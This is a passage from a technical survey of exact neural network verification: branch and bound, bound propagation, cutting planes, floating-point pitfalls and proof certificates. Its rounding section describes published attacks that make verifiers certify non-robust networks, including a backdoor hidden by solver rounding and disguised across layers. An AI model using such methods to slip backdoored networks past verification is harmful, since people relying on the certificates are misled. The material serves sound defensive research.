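| 1 | none | (0.7, 0.5) | −0.1 | branch on neuron 1 |
| 2 | 1 inactive | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1 | prune |
| 3 | 1 active | (0.7, 0.7) | −0.1 | branch on neuron 2 |
| 4 | 1 active, 2 inactive | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.1 | prune |
| 5 | both active | (0.7, 0.5) | 0.1 | prune |

Node 3 shows why branching can leave the bound unchanged. With neuron 1 active, a1 equals z1, so the relaxation no longer overestimates it. But the LP optimum then moves to the corner (0.7, 0.7), where z2 = 0 and the relaxation allows a2 = 0.2 when its true value is 0. The total error is therefore still 0.2, the same as at the root, where each neuron contributed 0.1.

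The final bounds are all positive, so the network is robust. Branch and bound solved five LPs, while checking each activation pattern separately would have taken four, so it saves nothing on a network this small. It saves work on larger networks through nodes like node 2, where one LP covers two patterns. With a hundred unstable neurons, pruning a node at depth ten discards 2^90 patterns.

### Choosing which neuron to split

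In this example, starting with neuron 2 also gives five nodes. In larger networks, the order can matter a great deal. Strong branching, a standard technique in MILP solvers, computes the bounds of the child nodes for several candidates and picks the candidate that improves the bounds most. This gives good choices but takes a lot of computation at each node.

Verifiers use faster versions of the idea, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compares two of them. BaBSR uses a formula to estimate how much each split would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons with the best BaBSR estimates, uses bound propagation to compute the actual bounds from splitting them, and picks the best. On 100 queries about a small CIFAR-10 classifier, switching the verifier from BaBSR to FSB reduced the mean number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 and the mean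 time from 226 to 118 seconds.

A verifier can also skip some nodes. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, found that bounds nearly always rise along a path from the root. In four of the five networks they tested, more than 97% of paths had no drop in the bound, and in the fifth, 72% had none. The bound can fall when a verifier that optimises its relaxation settles on worse slopes after a split.

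One method fixes several neurons at once, adding more at each step, until a proof succeeds. It then searches back for the shallowest node on that path where the proof still succeeds, since a shallower node covers more activation patterns. A second version predicts the right depth from how fast the bound has been rising. On 500 queries, the methods reduced mean verification time by 17% to 30%.

### Splitting the input region

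Branching can also divide the input box. Splitting the box in half at x1 = 0.5 leaves both neurons of the example unstable but narrows their bounds. The relaxation's lower bound on the margin is 0.23 in the half with x1 ≤ 0.5 and −0.03 in the other half. The verifier therefore splits the second half again at 0.6, which gives lower bounds of 0.14 and 0.02. This search also takes five nodes.

Starting with x2 would be a worse choice, because both halves then have a bound of −0.03 and need more splitting.

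Halving one input's range can tighten the bounds of every neuron when a network has few inputs, but it changes very little when the input has 784 pixels, and halving every pixel's range would give 2^784 boxes. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) leave the aircraft networks out of their tests of a ReLU-splitting verifier because these networks have only five inputs and need input splitting. According to *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024), the parallel mode of Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, by default splits input ranges if there are at most ten inputs and ReLUs otherwise.

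### Finding a counterexample early

If the network is not robust, a single counterexample proves it, and the solver does not need to finish the tree. At ε = 0.3, the root relaxation of the example has a margin of −0.4 and puts x1 at 0.8. Running the network on that input gives a real margin of −0.1 whatever value the LP chose for x2, so the search ends at the first node. Recomputing the activations this way is safer than rounding the indicators, because rounding may leave no feasible solution.

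Verifiers usually run PGD before the search too, since a successful attack takes very little time. Skipping this step can lead to timeouts. Bosman and colleagues ran SYMPHONY, a general-purpose open-source MILP solver, on digit classifiers without any attack, and report that most of the queries they expected to have counterexamples timed out.

### Repairing ReLUs before splitting them

Reluplex stores each ReLU as a pair of variables z and a with the rule a = max(0, z), and needs neither indicators nor big-M constants. It lets the pair violate this rule temporarily, just as the ordinary simplex method lets variables leave their bounds and then corrects them. Reluplex corrects violated bounds first, then violated ReLU rules.

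Here is one possible run on the example at ε = 0.3, where the query asks for a1 + a2 ≥ 0.5:

1. Start at (0.5, 0.5), where every z and a is 0. The sum is too small, so raise a1 to 0.5.
2. Neuron 1 is now broken, because z1 is still 0. Raise z1 to 0.5 by moving the input to (0.8, 0.7).
3. This raises z2 to 0.1 while a2 is still 0, so neuron 2 is broken. Raise a2 to 0.1.
4. All the rules and bounds now hold, so (0.8, 0.7) is an adversarial example.

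Reluplex found this input without splitting a ReLU. At ε = 0.2 there is no adversarial example, so the repairs would never succeed and the solver would have to split. Katz and colleagues split a ReLU only after it had needed five repairs. This approach, called lazy splitting, avoids splitting the many ReLUs that don't need it.

The solver also tightens bounds as it searches. Katz and colleagues found that once it had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the rest were often all stable. For the property about an intruder aircraft straight ahead and approaching, the 42 proofs took 52,080 splits, an average of 1,240 each. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 22, although each network has 300 ReLUs.

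If the bounds contradict each other, Reluplex can undo more than the latest split. For example, if it has made eight nested splits and the contradiction follows from the fifth, it can undo splits eight, seven and six without trying their other cases.

Marabou's default repair procedure instead adds up how far each ReLU is from satisfying its constraint and tries to reduce this total to zero, using random moves within the convex relaxation. If Marabou has to split, it picks the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. It also recomputes bounds through the whole network at every new node, which Reluplex did not do.

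Wu and colleagues also describe a change in how Marabou stores a split. Marabou adds variables before the search so that it can express each case as a new bound on a variable instead of a new equation. The simplex method can then keep its existing table of equations, which reduced its running time by more than half.

### Replacing the LPs with bound propagation

Early branch-and-bound verifiers solved an exact LP at every node, usually on a CPU. β-CROWN (Wang et al.) searches the same kind of tree but bounds many nodes at once on a GPU.

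A split adds a constraint such as z1 ≥ 0, which CROWN cannot use when it substitutes back to the inputs. β-CROWN therefore subtracts β·z1 from the function it is bounding, where β is any non-negative number. Since z1 ≥ 0 in this branch, the subtraction never raises the function, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the original. If the split makes the neuron inactive, β-CROWN adds β·z1 instead.

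For example, suppose a verifier must compute a lower bound on x1 + 2·x2 over the box with ε = 0.2, in the branch where neuron 1 is active. This branch adds the constraint x1 + x2 − 1 ≥ 0.

| β | Function after the subtraction | Smallest value in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 + 2·x2 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1 | x2 + 1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 3 − 2·x1 − x2 | 0.9 |

The true minimum in this branch is 1.3, at (0.7, 0.3), so β = 1 gives the exact answer. The other values give looser but valid bounds. β-CROWN improves its multipliers by following gradients, and its bound is sound whenever it stops.

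With the best multipliers and slopes, β-CROWN's bound equals the optimum of the LP that uses the same bounds on the hidden neurons. β-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than that LP, because it can tighten the bounds on the hidden neurons at the same time.

The multipliers are also necessary for completeness. Some branches contain no inputs, and a search that relies on plain CROWN may finish with unresolved nodes because plain CROWN cannot detect these empty branches. In β-CROWN, the bound for such a branch can grow without limit as the multipliers increase, which shows that the branch is empty.

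On the CIFAR-10 classifier mentioned above, an LP-based verifier using BaBSR averaged 1,021 branches in 2,368 seconds. β-CROWN with FSB explored roughly 4,000 times as many branches per second. The LP result came from an earlier paper and different hardware, so the ratio shows the scale of the difference but not how much of it is due to the algorithm.

### Borrowing cutting planes from a MILP solver

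β-CROWN makes up for a loose relaxation by exploring very many nodes. General MILP solvers explore far fewer, partly because they first add strong cutting planes that can connect neurons in several different layers. GCP-CROWN, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, combines the two approaches by giving every cutting plane its own multiplier, just as β-CROWN does for splits. Bound propagation can then use any linear inequality in the pre-activations, activations and indicators.

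The commercial solver CPLEX generates the cutting planes, with its branching turned off. CPLEX runs on the CPU while the branch-and-bound search runs on the GPU and picks up new cuts as they arrive. The search never waits for cuts, so a slow MILP solver cannot delay it. CPLEX derives all the cuts at the root, and they are valid throughout the tree.

The search also handles the easiest nodes first, whereas most verifiers start with the worst. This leaves the hard nodes until CPLEX has had time to produce better cuts.

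Zhang and colleagues compared three verifiers on 100 queries for each of three CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep. Each query had an hour, and a timeout counts as 3,600 seconds in the mean times:

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep | Mean branches on Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 118 s, 3 timeouts | 78 s, 2 timeouts | 5.7 s, none | 208,018 |
| Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds | 336 s, 3 timeouts | 204 s, none | 77 s, none | 8,523 |
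| GCP-CROWN | 4.1 s, none | 3.0 s, none | 3.9 s, none | 2,581 |

GCP-CROWN needed about one-eightieth as many branches as β-CROWN on the Base network. The mean times exaggerate the typical speedup, because three timeouts contribute 108 seconds to β-CROWN's mean of 118 seconds.

### Learning from pruned branches

For large networks, CPLEX may not return any cuts before time runs out. BICCOS, introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025), obtains cuts from the search itself. Whenever the verifier prunes a node, it has proved that no counterexample has that node's combination of neuron states. BICCOS turns this fact into an inequality that applies to the whole tree, whereas an ordinary search uses it only at that node.

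If P is the set of neurons the node fixes as active and Q the set it fixes as inactive, the inequality is

Σ_{i in P} δ_i − Σ_{i in Q} δ_i ≤ |P| − 1,

where |P| is the number of neurons in P. The left-hand side reaches |P| only if every neuron has the state it has in the pruned node, so the inequality excludes exactly that combination. For instance, if the verifier prunes a node where neurons 1 and 3 are both inactive, the inequality becomes δ1 + δ3 ≥ 1.

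Shorter inequalities exclude more patterns, so BICCOS tries to leave out neurons that are unnecessary for the proof. In the worked tree, node 4 has neuron 1 active and neuron 2 inactive, which gives δ1 − δ2 ≤ 0. But the bound is 0.1 even if only neuron 2 is fixed as inactive, so the verifier can drop neuron 1 and conclude that δ2 = 1.

BICCOS also grows several shallow trees before the main search. In the example, a tree starting with neuron 1 proves that any counterexample has δ1 = 1, and a tree starting with neuron 2 proves that it has δ2 = 1. Adding both constraints gives the root relaxation a bound of 0.1, which completes the proof.

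These inequalities differ from ordinary cutting planes because they remove real inputs. For example, the input (0.3, 0.3) has both neurons inactive and violates δ1 = 1. Removing them is safe in a search for counterexamples, because the verifier has already proved that the removed inputs are classified correctly. A solver looking for the exact smallest margin could not use these inequalities, because the input with the smallest margin might be among those removed.

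Benders decomposition, an older optimisation technique, uses the same kind of inequality without a conventional search tree. One solver proposes an activation pattern, a linear program tests it, and each failure adds an inequality that excludes the conflicting states. In *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verification of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the technique to hardware that searches over binary variables. Shortening the inequalities made their method up to 13.4 times as fast as standard baselines. They prove that the length needed depends on the number of inputs, so the guarantee is much weaker for images than for networks with few inputs.

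### Starting from an earlier search

Robustness studies often solve many similar queries, such as the same image at several radii. A warm start reuses work from an earlier query instead of starting a new tree. Bosman and colleagues tested this in SYMPHONY, which can save its search tree and cutting planes.

Reuse is easiest if only the constants on the right-hand side of the constraints change. Each old node still gives a valid lower bound that is linear in those constants, so the solver can update the bound without solving the LP again. Moving the edges of the input box changes only these constants. But recomputing the neuron bounds for the new box also changes the coefficients of the indicators, and the old bounds and cuts may no longer be valid.

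The experiments used ten images, three digit classifiers and a limit of one hour per query. For the network with two layers of 256 neurons, the results were:

| Difference between the two queries | Pairs | Second query alone | With a warm start | Pairs that became slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius; both robust | 648 | 730 s | 83 s | 12 |
| Radius; second query timed out alone | 21 | 3,600 s | 512 s | 0 |
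| Radius; both have counterexamples | 120 | 142 s | 731 s | 116 |
| Image | 113 | 1,635 s | 295 s | 16 |

Across all the networks, warm starts let the solver finish the second query in 255 of the 2,455 pairs after it had timed out without one, and slowed it down in 212. They also reduced the mean time from 978 to 350 seconds in some pairs that compared two different networks, although about a third of those queries took longer.

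Warm starts were harmful when both queries had counterexamples. An old tree mostly contains proofs that regions have no counterexamples, and reloading it probably takes time that the solver could spend searching for a counterexample.

The gains were measured against a weak baseline. Bosman and colleagues say that SYMPHONY is not a state-of-the-art verifier, and their encoding lacked the tight bounds such verifiers compute. The warm-started times also appear to leave out the first query, so the method saves time only if the user needed the first query's answer anyway.

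### Narrowing the gap from above

Verifiers based on bound propagation focus on raising the lower bound on the smallest margin. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) also lowers the upper bound by searching for inputs with very low margins. It stops when it finds a counterexample, when the lower bound is positive, or when the two bounds are closer than a chosen tolerance.

For the upper bound, it uses the equation z = a − s and passes the constraint a·s = 0 directly to a nonlinear solver, which searches for a local minimum. The solver may miss the global minimum, but any solution it finds corresponds to a real input, up to a small numerical tolerance.

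On 100 CIFAR-10 images with a radius of 0.03, these upper bounds were on average 0.003 above the true minimum, compared with 0.204 for PGD. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PGD, which took only 0.002 seconds on average, leaving time for many restarts. The margin at any permitted input is also a valid upper bound, so PGD yields one even when it finds no counterexample, contrary to what Li and colleagues say.

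E-Globe computes lower bounds with β-CROWN and chooses splits with a modified FSB rule. The rule favors splits that agree with the activation pattern of the best input found so far, because the true minimum is often nearby. On one difficult query, the modified rule raised the lower bound faster than ordinary FSB, with a clear difference after about 200 rounds. Reusing the parent node's solution also made the nonlinear solver two to five times as fast in one example. Both results need confirmation on more queries.

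After a split, the published pseudocode incorrectly sets the overall lower bound to the largest of the old bound and the two new ones. The overall bound should be the smallest bound among all remaining parts, since a counterexample could be in any of them.

### When to use a general MILP solver

A general MILP solver is a good choice when few neurons are unstable. In the E-Globe experiments, Li and colleagues found that Gurobi-style exact solving took as little as milliseconds on the easiest CIFAR-10 queries, but its time grew almost exponentially with the number of binary variables. With more than about 120 binary variables, it was typically a hundred times slower than E-Globe's upper-bound search. However, the MILP solver returned the exact minimum, while the upper-bound search does not prove robustness.

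MILP solvers also work well on small fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues excluded three competition benchmarks from their tests because MILP solvers can handle such networks directly. For some networks of this type, Wang and colleagues spent 80% of the time limit solving MILPs to tighten the neuron bounds before starting β-CROWN.

A MILP solver can also outperform some other verifiers on hard queries about somewhat larger networks if it starts with tight bounds. On a set of 30 CIFAR-10 queries, of which at most 27 were provable, Gurobi with α-CROWN bounds proved 15. The best tools entered in that year's verification competition proved 11, and GCP-CROWN proved 23. Zhang and colleagues found that Gurobi's cutting planes often settled a query with little branching.

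The advantage disappears on larger networks. On 72 queries about residual networks, Gurobi with the same bounds proved 46, while the verifier built on β-CROWN proved 58. Results were mixed on seven other image classifiers, most of them adversarially trained. On three of them, Gurobi proved 2 to 2.5 percentage points more images robust than β-CROWN but took 3 to 13 times as long. On the other four, it proved fewer, by up to 19.5 points.

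Because the two approaches succeed on different queries, Marabou has a mode that computes bounds itself and then passes the whole problem to Gurobi. A general solver is also convenient for queries that need an exact optimum or extra linear constraints, such as the generator limits in the power-grid example, because the user can ask for either without changing the algorithm.

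## Rounding errors, tolerances and checkable proofs

The big-M encoding is exact for real numbers, but solvers and networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer rounds after every operation. Double precision, the usual format in solvers, keeps about 16 decimal digits, and single precision, which is common in neural networks, keeps about 7. Because of rounding, the order of the terms can change the result of a sum. In double precision, 10^17 − 10^17 + 1 is 1, but 10^17 + 1 − 10^17 is 0, because 10^17 + 1 rounds back to 10^17.

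A robustness query therefore involves three different objects:

- the network in real arithmetic, which the encoding describes
- the network as executed, whose outputs depend on the number format, the hardware and the order of operations
- the solver's approximate calculation

A robustness claim can fail because the solver's result is wrong for the network in real arithmetic. Even if that result is correct, the claim can fail because the executed network behaves differently from the real-arithmetic one.

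### What a solver accepts as zero

Because of rounding, a solver cannot enforce every constraint exactly. It accepts a solution that violates each constraint by no more than a feasibility tolerance, and it treats a variable as an integer if its value is within an integrality tolerance of an integer. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives default values of 10^-6 for feasibility and 10^-5 for integrality.

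The integrality tolerance is dangerous when M is large. Suppose M = 1,000,000 and the solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero. The constraint a ≤ Mδ then becomes a ≤ 10, so a neuron that should be inactive can output 10. In the two-neuron network, both activations could be 10 at the starting input, giving a margin of −19.5 instead of 0.5. With the tight bound u = 0.4, the same δ allows an activation of only 0.000004.

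Violations within the feasibility tolerance can grow with depth, as interval widths do. If violations grow tenfold per layer, one of 10^-6 in the first hidden layer can reach 0.1 five layers later.

Tight constants are the simplest remedy. Gurobi's *Dealing with big-M constraints* calls these constraints "a regular source of instability" and suggests indicator constraints where the bounds cannot be tightened, although these often have drawbacks too. Gurobi support advises keeping coefficients between 10^-3 and 10^6 if possible. Xiao and colleagues set weights below 0.001 to zero for speed, which also removes coefficients below that range.

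Tolerances enlarge the set of assignments the solver accepts, so on their own they tend to produce false counterexamples. Running the network on the reported input easily exposes these. A false claim of robustness is much harder to detect, because there is no input to try. Such a claim can arise if rounding makes a feasible linear program look infeasible, lifts a branch-and-bound node's bound on the margin above zero, or makes a neuron's bounds too narrow. Gurobi's *Tolerances and Ill Conditioning* says that the company cannot prove mathematically that the solution returned for a MILP is optimal.

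### Adversarial examples for verified images

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for images that a complete verifier had wrongly certified. They used MIPVerify with Gurobi on two small convolutional networks, one for digits and one for CIFAR-10 photographs. Their method has three steps:

1. Darken a robustly classified image until the verifier only just certifies it. A further change in brightness of less than 10^-7 would make the verifier reject it.
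2. Use the verifier to find the input in the box with the smallest margin, which is now very close to zero.
3. Add random changes of at most 2 × 10^-7 to that input, staying inside the box, until rounding in the executed network tips it into another class.

They tried this on 32 images per dataset and five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, and found real adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases:

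| How the network computes convolutions | Digits, of 32 | Photographs, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, which explains why it was the easiest to exploit.

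The darkened images are at the edge of robustness, so the results are weak evidence of how often MIPVerify is wrong on ordinary images. But images like these exist for nearly every classifier. As an image changes gradually from a robust one into a misclassified one, the smallest margin in its box changes continuously from positive to negative, so it passes through positive values smaller than the rounding error.

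An incomplete verifier has some protection because its bounds are loose. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard could still mislead CROWN with a network they designed themselves, in which one neuron's largest possible pre-activation is exactly zero and the competing score is a constant 10^-7. CROWN proves that the neuron never activates. When the network is executed, rounding pushes the neuron's output above 10^-7 for some inputs, which changes the predicted class. They found such inputs for all five implementations.

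### A backdoor that the solver rounds away

The errors in those attacks are tiny. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built networks in which a single rounding error inside the solver hides a large change in behaviour. The key neuron computes

c = max(0, ω·b − ω + 1),

where ω is a huge weight and b is the output of an earlier neuron. When b = 1, the exact result is 1. The executed network adds the bias last, so it also gets 1. A MILP solver rearranges its constraints and may in effect compute ω + 1 − ω, which rounds to 0 if ω is above 2^53. It then treats the neuron as always inactive and never sees what the neuron switches on.

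MIPVerify was tested with three solvers (Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK) on 8,500 parameter settings. An adversarial example existed in every case, but all three solvers always reported that there was none.

Weights of this size are easy to spot, so the attack also spreads ω over 20 or 50 layers. For ω = 2^54, the average weight is then about 6.5 or 2.1, respectively. The disguised networks fooled all three solvers in more than 92% of cases at ω = 2^54, and in every case at larger values. A reviewer who looks only for unusually large weights would miss the attack, although the neuron bounds would still become enormous in the later layers.

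The most serious test added a backdoor to the 4,804-ReLU digit classifier, trained with a provable bound, that Tjeng and colleagues had verified. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the altered network's output shifts to the next digit. That pixel is black in every test image, so an attacker with ε = 0.1 can always trigger the backdoor. MIPVerify reported adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images, the same as for the original network, when the true figure was 100%.

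Zombori and colleagues also defended against the backdoor by randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion before verification. The two huge terms then no longer cancelled, and test accuracy stayed at 98.11%. The backdoor was permanently off in about half of the perturbed networks, so it does no harm there if the developer deploys the perturbed version. In one network where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. The defence targets this construction, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other numerical attacks are possible.

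### Differences between deployments

Better arithmetic in the solver would stop this attack, but the same neuron can hide a backdoor even from an exact solver. The designer fixes b at 1 and connects the neuron so that the backdoor opens when c = 0. In real arithmetic c is always 1, so an exact verifier correctly reports that the backdoor never opens. On a machine that adds the bias before subtracting ω, c is 0 and the backdoor is open, so the designer could test the network on a different machine and misuse it on this one.

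To rule this out, a verifier has to model the calculation on the machine that will run the network. That is difficult because parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order on each run. Zombori and colleagues point out that the number of possible orders can be exponential and a proof would have to cover all of them.

Another approach is to verify the program code instead of the mathematical network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies whether general-purpose software verifiers can do this. It gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic but sometimes does in its 32-bit version, a behavior the real-number model does not capture. Earlier attempts to use software verifiers on neural network code had mixed results.

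### Benchmarks with planted counterexamples

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false proofs. A false proof is hard to notice when no other tool can find a counterexample. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained networks to have counterexamples chosen in advance. One term of the training loss makes the network misclassify the chosen points, and another makes it resist PGD everywhere else. They kept only the counterexamples that could not be found by PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps or by AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. The benchmark has 26 small networks with 206 hidden counterexamples.

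They gave four verifiers 100 seconds per query, and three of the four reported false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on β-CROWN, and NeuralSAT, another branch-and-bound verifier, each "proved" all ten queries on two networks with average pooling. Both use a software library that assumed the pooling windows never overlap. The library's developers have since fixed it.
- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 queries on three networks with tanh activations or transformer layers. Its developers suspected its connection to Gurobi's quadratic solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

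On the 16 plain ReLU networks, none of the verifiers falsely proved any of the 137 queries. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because a verifier that runs out of time also passes this test, and the verifiers found very few of the counterexamples. MIPVerify was not among the tools tested. The known cause of failure was a wrong assumption in the code, not rounding.

### Counterexample rules in the 2026 competition

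The annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) needs a rule for borderline counterexamples because the right answer to a query is usually unknown in advance. When tools give different answers, the tool that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain that this changes the problem being solved. A robust network may have an adversarial example just outside the input box, so one tool could prove the property while another submitted an accepted counterexample to it.

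In 2026 the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, to check its outputs. An input whose output missed the violation condition by at most 10^-4 still earned full points, but the organisers could not use it to penalise a tool that had reported a proof.

For example, the two-neuron network at ε = 0.24999 has a smallest margin of 0.00002, so it is robust. The rules treat two possible submissions differently:

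| Submitted input | Distance from the start | Margin | Under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.75005, 0.5) | 0.25005 | −0.0001 | Not valid, because it lies outside the box |
| (0.74999, 0.5) | 0.24999 | 0.00002 | Full points, but no penalty for tools that proved robustness |

The first one would have counted with an input tolerance of 0.0001. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the new rule is a compromise. The reference program also rounds, so the fixed version makes borderline decisions reproducible but does not ensure that they are correct in real arithmetic.

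### Safety margins, outward rounding and exact solving

A user can allow for small errors by proving slightly more than necessary, for instance by verifying a larger radius or requiring a margin of at least 0.001. In the two-neuron network, requiring that margin lowers the largest provable radius only from just under 0.25 to 0.2495. This is sensible against accidental errors, but Jia and Rinard stress that it guarantees nothing. A designer can multiply the network's scores by any factor, so no fixed margin is safe. In the backdoor attack, the solver's error is as large as the signal.

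Outward rounding guarantees that the true value lies between the computed bounds, because the verifier rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. The same idea can correct an LP bound for rounding error. Suppose the terms in x1 should cancel, but rounding leaves 10^-9·x1. If x1 lies between 0 and 1, the leftover is at most 10^-9, so the solver can weaken its bound by that amount.

Some incomplete verifiers already use outward rounding to cover errors in the executed network too. Jia and Rinard consider this approach more practical for MILP verification than exact arithmetic. It makes the bounds slightly looser, and the guarantee depends on how the network runs, so switching to the Winograd algorithm or a 16-bit number format can invalidate it.

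Exact solving replaces floating-point numbers with fractions. Every floating-point weight is a fraction, so the solver can represent the network without error. Jia and Rinard name three obstacles:

- Exact MILP solvers are probably too slow for the amount of arithmetic in a neural network.
- The bounds in the big-M constraints must also be exact, and existing verifiers compute them in floating point.
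- The result holds only for a network that runs in exact arithmetic, which the common deep-learning libraries do not offer.

They argue for the first point without measuring it, and in 2020 they knew of no one who had applied exact solvers to network verification.

A developer can also remove the rounding problem by restricting the network to coarser values. If all activations and weights are multiples of 1/16 and all biases are multiples of 1/256, every weighted sum is a multiple of 1/256. Rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple of 1/256 then removes any error below 1/512, so the executed network matches the mathematical one. However, the developer has to train and deploy such a network, and Jia and Rinard describe the training of these networks as little studied.

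### Certifying an infeasible linear program

A solver can also stay fast and inexact if it produces evidence that a simpler program can check. If the network is not robust, the evidence is a counterexample. Otherwise, the solver has to show that the linear program at each leaf of its search tree, meaning each node it pruned, is infeasible.

The evidence for one leaf is a list of numbers called Farkas multipliers. Write the constraints as Av ≤ b, where v contains all the variables. A valid list y satisfies

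y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

Multiplying each inequality by its non-negative multiplier and adding the results cancels all the variables on the left and leaves a negative number on the right. For the sum to hold, 0 would have to be at most a negative number, so no assignment can satisfy all the inequalities. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every infeasible linear program has such multipliers.

Take the two-neuron network at ε = 0.2 and the leaf where both neurons are active. A counterexample needs a1 + a2 ≥ 0.5. Four inequalities are enough to rule it out:

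| Inequality | Multiplier | Contribution to the right-hand side |
|---|---|---|
| −a1 − a2 ≤ −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| a1 − x1 − x2 ≤ −1 | 1 | −1 |
| a2 − x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 1 | 0 |
| x1 ≤ 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 |

The terms on the left cancel, and the right side sums to −0.1. A small program can check this exactly, using fractions and a few multiplications and additions. The check does not depend on how the solver found the multipliers or how much it rounded. If rounding has made the multipliers invalid, the check fails, so no false proof is accepted.

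### From the leaves to the whole search

The search tree for this example has two other leaves. In one, neuron 1 is inactive, so a1 ≤ 0 and a2 ≤ 0.4. In the other, neuron 1 is active and neuron 2 is inactive, so a1 ≤ 0.4 and a2 ≤ 0. In each leaf, adding the two bounds to −a1 − a2 ≤ −0.5 again gives 0 ≤ −0.1.

The checker must also confirm that the leaves cover every case. Each split in the tree includes both states of a neuron, so any counterexample would satisfy the constraints of at least one leaf. Since all three leaves are infeasible, no counterexample exists.

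The bound of 0.4 also needs a proof, because an invalid bound could exclude real inputs. Its certificate is similar, except that the weighted inequalities must add up to the claimed bound instead of a contradiction. For z1 = x1 + x2 − 1, adding x1 ≤ 0.7 and x2 ≤ 0.7 gives z1 ≤ 0.4. Cutting planes can be certified in the same way if they follow from the linear constraints.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced proofs of this kind for verifiers that combine linear programs with case splits. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes how the proof tree is built during the search. Each split in the search creates the same split in the proof, and each leaf stores its multipliers. Some steps, such as deducing a ≤ 0 from z ≤ 0, rely on the ReLU rule instead of linear arithmetic. For these steps, the proof records the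 bound that justified the step, the multipliers that prove that bound, and the new bound.

These proofs use a form of Farkas' lemma that tolerates rounded multipliers. The constraints are equations plus a lower and an upper bound on every variable, and any weighted sum of the equations must also hold. The checker only has to confirm that the variable bounds make one side of this sum negative while the other is zero. Rounding can leave small extra terms in the sum, but the proof still holds if the bounds keep that side negative with those terms included. If a leaf fails the check, the user gets a warning, and a proof of that leaf from another solver can replace the faulty one.

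The checker could contain a mistake, but it is far simpler than a verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) goes further and proves the required version of Farkas' lemma in Imandra, a system for computer-checked mathematics.

Certificates add work during the search and can take a lot of storage, since the proof needs an entry for every leaf. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies how to shorten them. A certificate proves a statement only about the constraints that the checker receives, so if those constraints describe average pooling wrongly, the certificate can be valid for the wrong network. Even a correct certificate for the network in real arithmetic does not cover rounding when the network runs.

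### Proof-carrying verification in theory

In December 2025, Gokavarapu set out a general system of certificates for ReLU networks, with exact checkers for infeasible programs and for derived bounds. One theorem shows that an infeasible program with d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers, however many inequalities it contains. The digit classifier with two hidden layers of 200 neurons has 1,994 variables, including its indicators, so each leaf needs at most 1,995 non-zero multipliers.

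A companion paper, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025), extends this to the whole search by combining the certificates of the leaves into one proof for the entire input region. A certificate that relies on certain neuron states also proves that no counterexample has all of those states. The verifier can reuse this fact in other branches, much as BICCOS does.

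Both papers develop the theory. The first includes proofs and small examples worked by hand, and the second outlines planned experiments. Neither establishes how much time or storage the method would need on real networks.

One of Gokavarapu's hand-worked examples shows why the checking should be automatic. For a system of five inequalities, Gokavarapu prints the multipliers 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and states that the checker accepts them. The checker would reject them, because they leave −x1/4 − x2/4 on the left-hand side. The multipliers 1/4, 1/4, 1, 1, 1 cancel these terms and give 0 ≤ −1/12, so the program is infeasible as claimed, but the printed proof is wrong.

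## What has been verified, at what size and cost

In 2017, complete verifiers could handle networks with a few hundred neurons at most. By 2026, the best tools settled most queries about image classifiers with millions of parameters, and a few about a network with 138 million. They still fail on some networks with fewer than 100,000 parameters.

### The first exact adversarial accuracies

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to determine the exact adversarial accuracy of a digit classifier, which means settling every image in the MNIST test set. They ran MIPVerify with Gurobi on eight virtual processors with 8 GB of memory and allowed 1,200 seconds per image. For five classifiers, the solver finished on all 10,000 images:

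| Network | ε | Test error | Error found by PGD | Exact adversarial error | Earlier upper bound |
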